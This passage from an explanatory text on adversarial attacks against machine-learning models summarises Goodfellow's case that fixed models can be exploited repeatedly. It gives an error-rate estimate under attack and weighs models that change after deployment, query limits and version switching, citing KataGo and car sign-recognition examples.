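| Published attack code or a leaked model | Attacks previously rated too difficult |
| An incident that nobody can explain | A reconstruction of the scene, then variations on it |

### Models that change during use

Between updates, an attacker can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that this makes every fixed model an easy target. An attacker can run the test set attack and then keep repeating the first mistake. If the model errs on a share r of ordinary inputs and the attacker can submit m inputs, the error rate under attack is roughly

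$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

where 1/r is the average number of attempts needed to find the mistake. With a 2% error rate and 10,000 inputs, the attacker causes errors on 99.5% of inputs. To keep the rate under attack to 5%, the model would have to err on only about one ordinary input in 10,000. Adding fixed randomness does not solve the problem. If a wrong answer is the model's most likely response to some input, repeating that input produces an error at least half the time.

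Goodfellow therefore proposes models that keep changing after deployment. His simplest example stores every input and gives no answer if the same one is submitted again. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the error rate stays at or below r. He offers this only as a demonstration. Honest users may submit the same input, as when two people receive the same email, and an attacker can add a little noise to avoid an exact match. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once.

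The example suits an insurer better than a car. An insurer can hold back a photograph that closely matches one from an earlier claim. A car's camera never records the same image twice, and a looser match would flag a genuine stop sign that the car passes every day.

Goodfellow expects models that change over time to be necessary but probably not sufficient. He suggests also letting the system refuse doubtful cases, having people label suspicious inputs, and limiting queries. If a model errs on 2% of inputs, an attacker limited to five queries a day would take about ten days to find an error, and the model might have changed by then.

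Later experiments bear on the proposal only indirectly. Switching to spare models did not help in the RAND test, where each spare had less training data. Updated versions of KataGo still lost many games to newly trained attackers, but each version stayed fixed while those attackers trained. The Go results therefore support Goodfellow's diagnosis without testing his remedy. The sign memory in commercial cars also changes the system's behavior after each input, but it makes appearing attacks easier.

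A model that changes by itself is also hard to approve, because the version on the road is no longer the one that passed the tests. Goodfellow acknowledges that training updates often damage a model and that nobody can yet verify in advance that the updates will stay reliable. An operator could instead switch unpredictably between several versions that have all passed. The tester would then have to attack all the versions together, because a single pattern that fools every one of them would make the switching useless.
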